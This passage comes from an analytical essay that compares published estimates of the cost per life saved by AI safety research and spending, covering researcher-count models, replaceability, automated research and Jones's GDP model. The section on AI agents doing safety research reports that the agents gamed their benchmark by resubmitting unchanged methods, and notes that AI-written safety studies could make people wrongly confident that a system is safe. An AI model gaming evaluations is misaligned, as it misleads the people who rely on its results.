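The second model assumes that each added researcher reduces AI risk by the same amount. Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, so each of the 9,650 newcomers would avert about 10 microdooms, saving about 80,000 present lives in expectation. If returns diminish, the next person reduces risk by more than this and the last one by less.

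The third model estimates the effect of past work. It assumes that the existing 350 people have already reduced the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them achieved 90% of that reduction. Dividing 10 points by 350 gives a mean of 286 microdooms each, or 2.3 million present lives.

The first and third models are more consistent than they seem. With 350 people, the first model's formula implies that the field has already removed 10.2 points of risk, almost exactly the figure used in the third model. Their results differ because the third model gives the average effect (286) and the first gives the marginal effect (49). With this logarithmic curve, the average is ln N times the marginal effect, or about six times at 350 people. The marginal effect is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to join the field.

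Neither model gives evidence for the 10 points. Sempere guessed that the AI safety community has achieved a risk reduction of 0.01% to 2%. Scaling the first model down to match would give about 10 microdooms per additional person at the top of his range and 0.05 at the bottom.

### A larger field and a price

The field has grown since 2023, so each additional researcher now reduces risk by less. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, the freshman's post from April 2026, uses a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers. Around 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks.

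That count of 1,100 covers organizations known for AI safety work, so it misses many academics. Of 954 safety papers accepted at two large machine learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organization or funder. The number of people doing relevant research could be several times higher, although someone who writes one safety paper may spend most of the year on other things. The AI companies' own safety teams seem to be small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

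To get a cost per life, suppose that a researcher earns $150,000 a year and that management, office space and other overhead cost the same again. The total of $300,000 is also what a 2,000-hour year would cost at the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers. A ten-year career then costs $3 million. Keeping the first model's other assumptions gives:

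| People in the field | Where the number comes from | Microdooms averted by one more person | Present lives | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | The 2023 models | 50 | 397,000 | $8 |
| 1,100 | The 2025 count | 16 | 126,000 | $24 |
| 2,000 | An informal estimate for 2026 | 9 | 69,000 | $43 |
| 10,000 | A guess that includes many academics | 1.7 | 14,000 | $216 |

Even the last row's cost per life is far below that of GiveWell's top charities. But all four rows require a high starting risk. With 1,100 people, the formula implies that the field has already removed 12 percentage points of risk, which is impossible if the risk started at only 5%. Someone who believes it did could convert the model to relative terms. Each doubling removes 1.2 points, or 4.8% of a 25% risk. Removing 4.8% of a 5% risk per doubling instead would lower the second row to about 3 microdooms and raise its cost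 to about $120 per life.

### The 2026 calculator without future people

The freshman's calculator estimates what one new graduate would contribute before the arrival of AGI, when the author assumes that a safety career stops mattering. The graduate starts in May 2029 and has about 3.6 years. Junior researchers produce less than the average, so the calculator counts each of the first two years as 0.3 of a researcher-year and later ones as 0.7 or 0.8. This comes to 1.7 researcher-years, added to about 15,000 from the whole field. The rest is a multiplication:

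lives saved = people counted × probability of catastrophe × reduction per doubling × doublings added × counterfactual share

Adding 1.7 to 15,000 is 0.00016 of a doubling (1.44 × 1.7 ÷ 15,000). The author puts the counterfactual share, the part of the work that nobody else would have done, at 30% and calls this a judgment call. The reduction per doubling is 5% in the post and 7% in a later comment by the author. Neither figure is based on measurement. The post traces the approach to a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%.

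With the original 0.75% probability and 90 billion people, these inputs give about 1,700 lives saved at 5% per doubling and 2,300 at 7%. The post's total is $13.6 million in donations at $4,000 per life, or 3,400 lives. The published inputs don't quite reproduce that total, but a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in almost any of the inputs.

Most of the 90 billion people haven't been born. The calculator assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to AI, which gives 165 billion future people. It counts half of them, because the author estimates a 50% chance that humanity would recover from an AI catastrophe. Adding the people alive now brings the total to about 90 billion.

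Replacing that total with 8.3 billion, and assuming that a catastrophe would kill everyone, gives the number of present lives that one graduate saves:

| Probability of catastrophe | 5% less risk per doubling | 7% less risk per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75%, the post's mistaken default | 150 | 210 |
| 25%, Samotsvety's actual forecast | 5,100 | 7,100 |

Leaving out future people divides the result by 11, but correcting the probability raises it by more than that. Every figure in the table is under one microdoom, compared with 16 microdooms for the logarithmic model at 1,100 people. The calculator assumes the graduate has a short career at reduced productivity, and counts only 30% of it.

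Career length matters especially for someone who expects AGI soon. If AGI arrived at the start of 2030, the graduate would have about seven months to work, all at the lowest productivity, and would contribute roughly a tenth as much. Someone who fears an early catastrophe therefore has reason to enter a higher probability but also a shorter career. An experienced researcher who can start this month would lose much less of their contribution.

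### From one life a year to one every five minutes

A pair of estimates posted on the forum LessWrong, also in April 2026, works with life-years and divides the achievement of the whole field by its size:

| | Low case | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time until extinction | 30 years | 10 years |
| Life-years at stake by then | 83 billion | About 500 billion |
| What the field achieves | 1% chance of a 1% reduction | 50% chance of a 5% reduction |
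| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of work | 20 | 5 |
| Life-years saved per researcher per year | About 40 | About 1 million |

At 40 life-years per life, the low case is one life saved per researcher per year. The best guess is 25,000, or about one for every five minutes of work. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, saving a life costs $300,000 in the low case and $12 in the best guess. The best guess also includes some people born between now and the catastrophe, but they account for less than a fifth of the life-years.

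Both cases treat the risk reduction as percentage points, multiplying it directly by all the life-years at stake. If the 1% and 5% are instead shares of a 10% risk, the researcher saves a tenth as many lives. The low case amounts to 0.01 microdooms per researcher over 20 years, and the best guess to 10 over five years.

The low case is too pessimistic in one way. It assumes that everyone has 40 years left, so only a quarter of the life-years remain after 30 years. But young people have much longer, and about 70% of today's population would still be alive then. If we count deaths instead of life-years, each researcher would save about three people per year under the same assumptions, at a cost of $100,000 per life. That is still about 20 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save a life, so someone who accepts the low case and counts only present lives should give to those charities instead.

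### Who would have done the work otherwise

Suppose that Ann and Ben apply for the same safety job, and Ann gets it. She would avert 10 microdooms in it, and he would have averted 8. Her contribution depends on what happens to him:

net contribution = Ann's work − Ben's work in the same job + Ben's safety work elsewhere

If Ben leaves the field, the net reduction from hiring Ann is only 2 microdooms. If he finds another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty and averts 6 there, the net reduction is 8. She gets credit for the full 10 only if her own job would have stayed empty without her.

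The 30% in the calculator represents this whole chain of events. Its author argues that candidates aren't fully replaceable because applications to the training program MATS grow by 80% a year, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field grows much more slowly. *AI safety undervalues founders* puts the growth in researchers at 25% a year. But the gap could equally mean that candidates are becoming more replaceable, since more of them are competing for each job.

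Interviews with employers help explain the gap. In late 2025, John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others, which forces organizations to turn away promising juniors even when they have the money to hire them. A junior who needs supervision may therefore take a place that someone almost as good would have filled. A senior researcher who can supervise four juniors creates places that would not otherwise exist, so part of the juniors' work belongs in the senior researcher's total.

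*AI safety undervalues founders*, written by the founder of a safety organization, draws a similar conclusion about people who start organizations or training programs. Growth of 25% a year makes the field six times as large in eight years, less than the 10 to 100 times imagined in the post. If new organizations create jobs that wouldn't exist otherwise, their founders are harder to replace than the people they hire. Faster growth would also reduce how much each later recruit adds.

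The 30% replaceability adjustment doesn't apply when a donor pays for an additional position, because nobody would do that job without the grant. Using the calculator's other inputs with 7% per doubling, a graduate's 3.6 years of work would save about 710 present lives at the 0.75% probability. At $300,000 a year, each life costs about $1,500, or about $45 if the probability is 25%. The donor's equivalent of Ben is the new employee's previous job. If the employee comes from another safety organization that can't find a replacement, the grant has mostly moved work from one organization to another.

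### Typical and exceptional researchers

In the third of the 2023 models, the median researcher averts 31 microdooms, and a researcher at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, so more than nine in ten researchers avert less than the average. If the same proportions hold in the logarithmic model at 1,100 people, the median newcomer averts under 2 microdooms instead of 16, and the cost per life rises from $24 to about $220.

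Whether to use the mean or the median depends on how much one knows. A donor who funds hundreds of fellowships can expect something near the mean, because a large group will probably include some of the exceptional people. A student with no information about their own ability should also use the mean, since they might be exceptional. If the student then does a few years of middling research, the median would be a better guess.

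The assumption that a tenth of the people do 90% of the work is more extreme than publication records show. The freshman's post cites a study of Norwegian universities in which the most productive fifth of tenured faculty produced half of the publications, and the least productive half produced 15%. Researchers' effects on AI risk may be more unequal than their publication counts, because a hundred minor papers may matter less than one method that every AI company adopts.

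A researcher's effect on risk may also be negative. In the skewed model, every researcher has a positive effect, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, replied to the freshman that the hard part is doing more good than harm. He argued that even worthless research takes attention away from better work, and that exaggerated results encourage false hope. Another commenter pointed to the default settings for a small AI safety project in a model by Rethink Priorities. Under these settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of doing nothing, and if it has an effect, that effect has a 30% chance of being harmful. If the harmful effects are as large as the good ones, they cancel about 43% of the expected benefit.

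### AI systems that do safety research

All the estimates so far assume that people do the research. Chen and colleagues gave some of it to AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to train small language models to stop showing ten known faults, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, testing them against benchmarks and sharing their results.

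Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 6.4 hours costs about $128, not counting the processors that train the models. Eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200. Chen and colleagues also gave new agents the human ideas as starting points, but these agents did no better than those that chose their own direction.

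The contest favored the agents in some ways. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a better score, but Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts. The larger limitation is that people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that someone still has to decide which numbers are worth improving, and that it is hard to test whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

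The value of one more person depends on which kind of work they do. Suppose, for illustration, that the 1,100 people in the field divide evenly between running experiments and judging what to test and what the results mean, and that doubling either kind of work removes half as much risk as doubling both. Before AI agents arrive, one more person of either kind averts 16 microdooms. If agents then multiply the amount of experimental work by 100, one more human experimenter averts 0.16 microdooms. One more person with good judgment still averts 16, because the effect depends only on how much judgment the field already has. If experiments were useless without someone to judge them, one more person with good judgment would avert more.

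Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects experiments to be the easiest part of safety research to automate, since they need nearly the same skills as the AI research that companies are automating anyway. He therefore gives higher priority to work that makes the experiments more useful, such as deciding what to measure. The employers Teichman interviewed similarly thought that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who could choose research directions and check what AI systems produce.

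Checking may become especially valuable because AI-written safety research could make people wrongly confident that a dangerous system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AI researchers aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake, so a hundred studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they appear. A person who catches such a mistake before a company releases the system might avert far more risk than someone who adds another study.

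AI systems are still worse than people at some of this judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed strong preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in proposals written by AI. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were written by AI, rated them close to human papers in presentation but furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed.

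That advantage may not last for a whole career. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI systems design a series of experiments and learn from the results. A system that matches an expert's score with half the computing work counts as twice as good. By this measure, the best models' ability doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The tasks came from AI development in general, and choosing which safety problems matter may improve more slowly. But someone who already has good judgment can use it now, while a student who graduates in 2029 can't count on human judgment still being scarce.

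## Published costs per life and why they differ

Published estimates of what it costs to save one life by preventing human extinction run from about $1 to about $300,000. They come from versions of the same formula. The difference is mainly due to how much money it takes to remove a given share of the risk, and secondly to the probability of catastrophe. Jones starts from what a life is worth, so his calculation doesn't produce a cost per life.

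### Lewis and the estimates before his

Lewis considered extinction from any cause, not just AI. He assumed a 1% risk spread evenly over the century, or 0.01% a year. His hypothetical project costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk, so each year of funding lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 7.6 billion people alive, that saves 7,600 expected lives at about $132,000 each. At 32.5 remaining years per person, it saves 247,000 life-years at about $4,000 each.

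His published figures come instead from a simulation, in which he entered ranges because he was unsure of the inputs. The simulated project saved an average of 330,000 life-years, and the cost per life-year averaged $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He warned that choosing differently shaped ranges could change the results by a factor of about two.

Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is good value for someone who counts only existing people, but probably not the best value. Saving a year of life this way costs less than rich countries pay to save one through additional health care, but more than it costs the best global health charities. He considered his numbers cautious. Someone who thought the risk was ten times as high, or ten times as easy to reduce, would estimate a tenth of his cost. He pointed out that this would be a disagreement about facts, not about the moral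 status of future people.

He took his estimate of the project's effectiveness from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biological weapons, but not their cost. They assumed that a 1% cut in risk would cost $250 billion over a century, while his project costs $100 billion. With their cost and his other central inputs, each life saved would cost $329,000.

Lewis knew of no earlier attempts, but readers pointed him to several. One reader had calculated in 2017 that if AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and another $1 billion of safety research removes 1% of that risk, the research saves a life for $125. The reader said they were probably not quite that optimistic. Another reader had helped build a model at the Centre for Effective Altruism in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower existential risk by 1 percentage point. At £50,000 per researcher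 per year, saving a healthy year of life cost about £2. In hindsight, this reader thought the figure should have been at least 10 to 100 times higher.

### Estimates from 2021 and 2022

Denkenberger and colleagues (2021) report that AI safety saves lives in the present generation for $16 to $12,000 each. They give this range in a single sentence and cite unpublished results for it. They compare it with $900 to $7,000 for global health charities and conclude that AI safety is underfunded even if future generations don't count.

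Their figures for how much of humanity's potential each dollar preserves, 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹², make it possible to rebuild the range roughly. If losing that potential means that everyone dies, then:

cost per life saved = 1 ÷ (people counted × risk removed per dollar)

With 8 billion people, this gives $25 to $15,600, somewhat higher than the published range of $16 to $12,000. Matching that range would take a population of about 12.5 billion at the low end and 10.4 billion at the high end. The UN doesn't expect the population ever to get that high, so the unpublished calculation probably used a slightly different version of the model.

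In a newsletter in late 2021, Todd wrote that it might be possible to reduce existential risk by 1 percentage point for $10 billion, but that reducing it by another point might cost $100 billion or more. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the first point would cost $125 per life saved and the second at least $1,250. He thought existential risk could be the most important problem even for someone who counts only the present generation, but he didn't think it clearly was.

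Lifland's estimate from 2022 is the easiest to follow:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 10% risk × 1% of the risk removed) = $375 per life

Lifland estimated that reducing existential risk in general costs $125 to $1,250 per life. In the same comparison, animal welfare cost $450 for the equivalent of a human life, and GiveWell's charities cost $4,500 per life. Because the inputs were so rough, Lifland treated options within a factor of 10 to 100 as about equally good. Lifland had been suspicious of the claim that people should work on the same problem whether or not they care about future generations, and concluded that strongly favoring existential risk may require caring about future people.

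Lifland's estimate of $375 per life is far below the top of Denkenberger and colleagues' range, yet Lifland drew the more cautious conclusion. They disagree about how large an advantage must be to justify acting on it.

### Newer estimates

In an online discussion, a participant asked how AI safety could beat GiveWell's charities without counting future people. Another replied that with $500 million, a donor could either prevent about 100,000 deaths through GiveWell or roughly double everything that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety. The AI grants would save as many lives in expectation if they lowered the risk of extinction by 0.00125 percentage points. The first participant then suggested figures of 80% for the chance of AGI within our lifetime, 5% for the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, 10% for the chance that the catastrophe kills everyone, and 1% for the share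 of the problem that Open Philanthropy's grants had solved so far. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.004 percentage points, or 320,000 lives at about $1,560 each.

That is about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell. Both participants agreed that the case was not clear-cut. The participant who had calculated the break-even point thought the 5% and 10% figures were too low, and pointed out that a catastrophe could kill many people without killing everyone.

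*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* takes the median of several people's minimum standards for funding work on existential risk, which is a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about $580 per life for a population of 8 billion. Like Linch's range, this is what funders would accept, not an estimate of what their money achieves. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Safety* gives a range of $1.06 to $1,200 per life but lists no inputs. It also says AI safety could be up to 4,480 times as effective as GiveWell's charities at $4,500 per life, but $4,500 divided by $1.06 is about 4,250.

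Holden Clark (2025), a school student, published estimates of $3,550 and $89,100 per life, but these count a trillion lives, most of them in the future. He started from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion for a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, then multiplied by a 14.4% probability that AI causes one. This counts the probability twice, because the 0.1% is already an absolute reduction in risk. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today and removing the extra multiplication, the cost would be $50,000 per life if the catastrophe killed everyone. The higher estimate comes from his argument that AI would run short of human-written training data and progress would slow sharply, which hasn't happened so far.

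His separate calculation for AGI arriving within 20 years counts only people alive now. He assumed that $1 billion would have a 3% chance of stopping Western countries from building misaligned AGI. Success would lower the chance of anyone building it by only 1 percentage point, because others still could. He also assumed that the catastrophe would kill 10% of the world's population and that regulation would only delay it by ten years, so he counted each delayed death as an eighth of a life saved. The result is 30,000 lives saved at about $33,000 each, and he recommended malaria treatment instead. If the money prevented the deaths altogether, the same inputs would give about $4,200 per life.

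*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) compares a researcher's work with donating to an effective charity. In the low case, at $300,000 per life, a year of research does slightly less good than donating £3,000. In the best guess, at $12 per life, matching a researcher's work would take donations of £62.5 million a year.

*Introducing Impact List* (2026) describes a website that ranks wealthy philanthropists by the good their donations do. According to a commenter, the site's figure for AI risk is $137 per life over the next 100 years. The site's creator relied heavily on AI models to research the estimates, and didn't distinguish the average effect of money from the effect of the next dollar. The estimates assume that lowering existential risk by one in a million costs $1.2 million, and count 80 healthy years as one life. At $137 per life, that implies about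 700 billion life-years at stake, nearly twice what people alive today have left, so the figure must include many people not yet born. Counting deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive today instead gives $145 per life, which is almost the same by coincidence.

The commenter, who had worked on Denkenberger and colleagues' model, said its median was $2.5 million for the same reduction and considered this good agreement. But the AI models drew on existing research by effective altruists, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

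The table puts the calculations in the same form. "Relative" means a share of the risk, "points" means percentage points, and a dash means the estimate doesn't use or report that input separately.

| Estimate | People | Probability | Death share | Risk removed | Money | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, central inputs, 2018 | 7.6 billion | 1% | 1 | 1% relative | $100 billion | $132,000 |
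| Denkenberger and colleagues, 2021 | – | – | – | 0.0008–0.5 points | $1 billion | $16–12,000 |
| Lifland, AI, 2022 | 8 billion | 10% | 1 | 1% relative | $3 billion | $375 |
| Lifland, all existential risk, 2022 | 8 billion | – | 1 | 0.01 points | $100 million–$1 billion | $125–1,250 |
| Online discussion | 8 billion | 4% | 0.1 | 1% relative | $500 million | $1,560 |
| Clark, early AGI, 2025 | 8 billion | – | 0.1 | 0.03 points, for ten years | $1 billion | $33,000 |
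| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low case, 2026 | 8.3 billion | – | 1 | 0.01 points | $60 billion | $300,000 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, best guess, 2026 | 8.3 billion, plus births | – | 1 | 2.5 points | $3.75 billion | $12 |
| *Introducing Impact List*, 2026 | Everyone in the next 100 years | – | – | 0.0001 points | $1.2 million | $137 |

The 2026 estimates convert life-years into lives, so their costs don't follow exactly from the other columns. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* isn't in the table because it counts about 90 billion people.

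### From $132,000 to $375

Lewis's central inputs give a cost per life about 350 times Lifland's, although both calculations count everyone alive and assume that everyone dies. Replacing his inputs with Lifland's one at a time accounts for the whole gap:

| Change | Cost per life after the change | Divides the cost by |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's central inputs | $131,600 | |
| 8 billion people instead of 7.6 billion | $125,000 | 1.05 |
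| A 10% risk instead of 1% | $12,500 | 10 |
| $3 billion instead of $100 billion for a 1% relative cut | $375 | 33 |

The order of the changes doesn't matter, since the formula only multiplies and divides.

The factor of 10 understates the difference in estimated AI risk, because Lifland's 10% covers AI alone while Lewis's 1% covers every cause of extinction. The two figures also cover different events, since Ord's 10%, which Lifland used, includes catastrophes that people survive. If the catastrophes in Ord's estimate killed half of the population on average, Lifland's cost would double to $750, and the gap would shrink to about 175 times.

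The factor of 33 comes from Lewis's larger yearly budget ($1 billion against Lifland's $100 million) and longer program (100 years against 30). The programs differ in length because the two calculations make different assumptions about how long the protection lasts. In Lewis's, each year's spending lowers only that year's risk. In Lifland's, 30 years of spending remove 1% of the whole century's risk, which could happen if researchers found a lasting solution. If Lifland's protection instead ended with the funding, and the risk were spread evenly over the century, the program would remove only 0.3% of the century's risk, and each life would cost $1,250.

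Technical research seems more likely to provide lasting protection than monitoring AI companies or enforcing regulations. A method that works keeps working after the grants run out, while monitoring and enforcement need continued funding.

Estimates can also reach similar costs from different inputs. The $1,560 from the online discussion is close to the top of Lifland's range for general existential risk. But compared with Lifland's AI estimate, it is based on two-fifths of the probability, a tenth of the death share and a sixth of the money. The smaller sum of money partly offsets the lower probability and death share, so the cost per life is only about four times as high.

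### Averaging costs or averaging lives

Lewis reports that $1 billion saves an average of 330,000 life-years and that the average cost per life-year is $9,200. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000, but both averages can be correct, because averaging the costs per life-year gives a different answer from dividing $1 billion by the average number of life-years saved.

Suppose the $1 billion project is equally likely to save 60,000 or 600,000 life-years, an average of 330,000. The cost per life-year is $16,700 in the bad case and $1,700 in the good case, which averages to about $9,200. But someone who funded one project of each kind would spend $2 billion and save 660,000 life-years, at about $3,000 each. The average of the two costs is higher because it weights them equally, even though the good project saves ten times as many life-years.

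As with Sempere's model, the right figure for a donor who wants to save as many expected lives as possible is the money spent divided by the average number of lives saved. Lewis's inputs therefore give about $3,000 per life-year, a third of the cost he published. In his simulation, that comes to about $99,000 per life, less than the $132,000 from his central inputs because the simulated project removes more risk on average. His conclusion still holds, because GiveWell's charities, at roughly $41 to $74 per life-year for saving two-year-olds, would be at least 40 times as cost-effective.

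The wider the uncertainty, the more the choice of average matters. A common way to model a quantity that could be many times higher or lower than expected is a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the cost, then:

average of the costs = (money ÷ average lives saved) × e^(*σ*²)

Suppose that Denkenberger and colleagues' $16 and $12,000 mark the 5th and 95th percentiles of such a distribution. These percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so *σ* is ln(12,000 ÷ 16) ÷ 3.29, or about 2. The same distribution then gives three very different answers:

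| Way of summarizing the range | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| Money divided by average lives saved | $58 |
| Median cost | $440 |
| Average of the costs | $3,300 |

At $3,300 per life, AI safety would be about as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, but at $58 it would be at least 50 times as cost-effective. The $58 figure is the right one for comparing expected lives saved, but nearly two-thirds of those lives come from the most optimistic 5% of cases. A donor who thinks those cases are impossible should expect to pay much more than $58 per life.

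Lifland avoided the choice by using a single number for each input. If the 1% is a middle guess and the true effect could be far larger, the average effect is above 1% and the cost is below $375. If Lifland meant the 1% as an average that already includes unlikely successes, the $375 needs no adjustment.

### The input that changes the answer most

Starting from Lifland's $375 and changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each. The ranges come from the estimates covered so far:

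| Input changed | Most favorable value | Least favorable value | Cost per life | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | 8.3 billion | 7.6 billion | $361–395 | 1.1 |
| Death share | 1 | 0.1 | $375–3,750 | 10 |
| Probability | 25% | 0.03% | $150–125,000 | 830 |
| Money to remove 1% of the risk | $18 million | $250 billion | $2–31,000 | 14,000 |

The 25% is Samotsvety's forecast of an AI takeover, and the 0.03% is the low end of Freitas-Groff's range for extinction. The $18 million is the low end of Sempere's estimate for safety research, converted to a 10% risk, and the $250 billion is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure for biological weapons.

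The money needed to remove 1% of the risk has by far the widest range. This is also true among the published calculations that report a relative reduction. Their costs for a 1% reduction range from $500 million in the online discussion to $100 billion in Lewis's calculation, a factor of 200, while their probabilities and death shares each vary only tenfold.

For a skeptic, though, the probability can matter more. Replacing Lifland's 10%, which is near the top of the range, with 0.03% multiplies the cost per life by 333, while replacing the $3 billion with $250 billion multiplies it by 83. Optimists have little room to raise the probability, and even 25% only lowers the cost to $150. They can lower it to $2 by assuming that safety research is as effective as Sempere's most favorable guess.

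## Calculations that start from what a life is worth

Economists who advise governments often start from what it is worth paying to save a life, then work out how much it would be worth spending to avoid a given risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 or so that the US economy produces per person in a year.

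most worth spending = people counted × absolute risk reduction × death share × value of a life

If saving a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of extinction for 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. Removing a hundredth of that risk would be worth $340 billion. A project passes this test if it costs less than $10 million per life saved.

### Where the $10 million comes from

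The $10 million is called the value of a statistical life. As Shulman and Thornley explain, agencies estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Researchers can estimate what a life is worth by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

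These figures measure what people will give up for their own safety, so they are higher in richer countries. They also come from risks of about 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk that small may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, which is a hundred times larger.

### How Jones's model works

Jones's published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), begins with Covid-19. The United States lost about 4% of GDP while trying to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He adds that $100,000 per person, spread over two decades, is roughly 5% of GDP a year. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no value. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school,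 puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

Covid is a weak guide to how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Jones grants that there is little reason to think 4% was optimal, and the two percentages don't show how many deaths the lost output prevented. The economist Danial Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that Covid was clearly killing people and that the costs of fighting it were well defined. With AI, the danger is more speculative and it is less clear what to spend money on.

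The model itself doesn't depend on Covid. One representative person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a period, usually ten years, humanity either dies out or survives, and survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. The person chooses the spending that gives the highest total of:

utility of consumption now + (1 − remaining risk) × discounted value of the rest of life

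Each dollar given up hurts more than the last, because the person has less left to live on. Each dollar also removes less risk than the one before:

remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − *m*) + *m* × (1 − *e*)^*G*]

Here *m* is the share of the risk that spending can remove, *e* is the share of that removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, and *G* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1% and both *m* and *e* are one-half. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. Further spending cannot lower it below 0.5%.

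Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input evenly from a range:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |

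### What the model recommends

With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
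| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% |

If spending reduces risk more effectively, the best share to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a smaller amount removes most of the risk that can be removed.

Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It is at least 1% in about 65% of them, but zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would remove too little risk to justify spending it. Starting from the baseline, that happens if the risk is only 0.1%, if money can remove only a tenth of it, or if a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable part. When Jones allowed risks as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and optimal spending was zero in only 13% of the simulations.

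The share of simulations in which the best choice is to spend nothing depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is useless. Jones drew effectiveness evenly from 0% to 99%, so spending a year's GDP removes less than a tenth of the removable risk in only about 10% of the simulations. Someone who doubts that anybody knows how to control a superintelligent AI would give such low effectiveness far more weight.

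Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask whether they should. In their baseline, even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, building it would be justified only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. By that standard, Jones's 1% risk would be a reason not to build it.

### Jones's assumptions as a cost per life

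Jones's baseline implies a cost per life. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per American and removes 0.25 percentage points of risk:

$85,000 ÷ 0.0025 = $34 million per American life saved

Spending the second year's GDP removes half as much risk, so it costs $68 million per life saved. Even the first dollars spent, which are the best value, save only about one life per $25 million.

Under Lashkari's condition for the best level of spending, spending should continue until another dollar per person lowers each person's risk by only 1 in 10 million, when saving one more life costs $10 million. In the baseline, even the first dollar is past that point, at $25 million per life. Spending a year's GDP would cost each American $85,000 for a risk reduction worth $25,000. This direct test is therefore much less favorable than the model's 15.8% of GDP a year, and that percentage shouldn't be taken as evidence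 that AI safety would save American lives for under $10 million each.

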